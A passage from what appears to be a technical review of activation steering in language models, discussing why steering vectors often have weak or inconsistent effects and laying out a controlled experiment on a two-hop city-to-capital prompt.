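|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 |
| 50 | +7.2 | +0.013 |
| 75 | +8.2 | −0.025 |
| 100 | +15.2 | −0.050 |
| 150 | +12.8 | −0.080 |

The average wager rose whichever way Walsh and Barkett steered, so the direction doesn't control the wager. The result for risk is less clear. Average risk was highest at a steering strength of −50 and fell as the strength rose from 50 to 150, the pattern a very weak effect would produce. They don't give error bars, and steering sometimes disrupted the answer format. Only about 480 of the 648 prompts gave usable answers both with and without steering.

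In a separate test, the model had to say whether an outcome was open or settled. Steering in one direction raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering in the other lowered it to 12.0%. The vector therefore had a small effect on the direct judgement and almost none on the decision. But this test used a slightly different vector, and some prompts repeated the instruction by mistake.

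Even without steering, the model was right only 52% of the time on this direct judgement, close to guessing. Its wagers may not depend on whether an outcome is settled, in which case no placement of the vector would change them through that concept. An experimenter should check this first by rewriting the prompt and seeing whether the decision changes. Walsh and Barkett also edited only the last token, while the words that describe the outcome come earlier, so the position may have been wrong too. They call for tests at other layers and at all positions.

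### Effects that vary in sign between inputs

A vector can also appear to do nothing on average because it steers the model the right way on some inputs and the wrong way on others. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer. A negative slope means the vector steers the model the wrong way. On several sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

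Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues balanced these labels when they built the vectors. They added every vector at the last token, so their results don't show whether another position would have been more reliable.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vectors. All seven kinds of prompt they tried produced vectors that worked on average, but the effects varied widely and many were in the wrong direction. Steering was more effective when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated.

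The mean difference vector represents the pairs well only if their differences point in similar directions. Suppose the differences all have the same length and an average cosine similarity of c with one another. In a large set, their average cosine similarity to the mean is about √c. If c is 0.04, that similarity is only 0.2, so the mean vector captures little of what changes in a typical pair.

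Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and concluded that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This evidence is a correlation across behaviours. Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors in single heads, which shows that good separation doesn't guarantee the right effect.

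### A test on one two-hop question

An experimenter can separate most of these explanations with a prompt that names two cities, such as "Seattle is rainy. Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model should answer "Austin", or "Sacramento" when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas". If it fails either check, the prompt is unsuitable.

The main measure is the logit for "Sacramento" minus the logit for "Austin". This shows changes too small to alter the top answer and changes in the wrong direction. It also helps to record the logit for "California" and to ask a second question, such as the state's postal abbreviation. A vector that only promotes the word "Sacramento" should not change the abbreviation to "CA".

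1. **Copy the whole activation.** At each layer, copy the activation at "Oakland" into the original prompt at "Dallas". This shows which layers are early enough and roughly how large an effect to expect. In the shorter Dallas prompt that Zahedi and colleagues used, copying worked up to layer 24. Repeat the copy at the last token.
2. **Add a fixed vector at "Dallas".** Subtract the average activation at the names of Texan cities from the average at the names of Californian cities, leaving out Dallas and Oakland. Try every layer at which copying worked. Start with a vector a tenth as long as the activation, and double it until the text breaks down. Test both signs.
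3. **Add random directions of the same length.** Use at least 20, at the same token, layer and strength. If they are no different in kind from the real vector, the chance that the real one has the largest effect is only 1 in 21.
4. **Move the same vector to "Seattle".** Scale it to the same fraction of the activation's length there, then repeat the full range of strengths, because positions differ in how much steering they tolerate.
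5. **Remove Texas before adding California.** This shows whether the original concept was outweighing the new one.

Zhang and colleagues' results show why random directions are needed as a control. In Chameleon-7B, removing their direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the grid task from 47.2% to 34.0%, and adding it back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 points. But random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, so the recovery depended little on which direction was added. Doubling the strength reduced accuracy to zero, so a coarse search could easily have missed the useful range.

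A random vector with the same length as the steering vector may not change the output by the same amount. For small additions, the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the change is about half the square of the capacity, with the steering strength included. If a difference-of-means vector has 1.9 times the capacity of a random vector of the same length, the random vector produces only about 28% as much KL divergence. A second random control should therefore be longer, so that it changes the probabilities by the same amount overall.

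The outcomes in this table are hypothetical.

| If this happened | The likely explanation would be |
|---|---|
| Copying and the vector both work at "Dallas", but the vector does little at "Seattle" | The model reads the state from "Dallas", and the vector suits that token |
| Copying works at "Dallas", but the vector fails at every layer and strength | The direction is wrong, so try another source |
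| The vector works only after removing Texas | The old concept was outweighing the new one |
| Copying fails at "Dallas" but works at the last token | The edit comes after the handoff |
| Copying fails at each token alone but works at both together | The model uses more than one copy of the concept |
| Random directions work as well as the vector | The change comes from general disturbance |
| The model answers "California" | The vector promotes the word without leading the model to the capital |
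| The vector works equally well at "Seattle", and the second answer also fits California | The inference doesn't depend on the placement, which counts against the claim about workspace roles |

Copying activations at "Seattle" would not be a useful check. Both prompts are identical up to that point, so their activations there are the same and the copy changes nothing.

The California vector may fail at "Seattle" only because almost any vector has little effect at that token. To rule this out, an experimenter could use the prompt "Ann lives in Seattle and Tom lives in Dallas. The capital of the state where Tom lives is", and then ask the same question about Ann. If the claim is right, the vector should produce "Sacramento" at "Dallas" only when the question is about Tom, and at "Seattle" only when it is about Ann. A general difference between the two positions could not cause that reversal.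 Since steering effects vary a lot between inputs, the experimenter should repeat the test with many pairs of cities.
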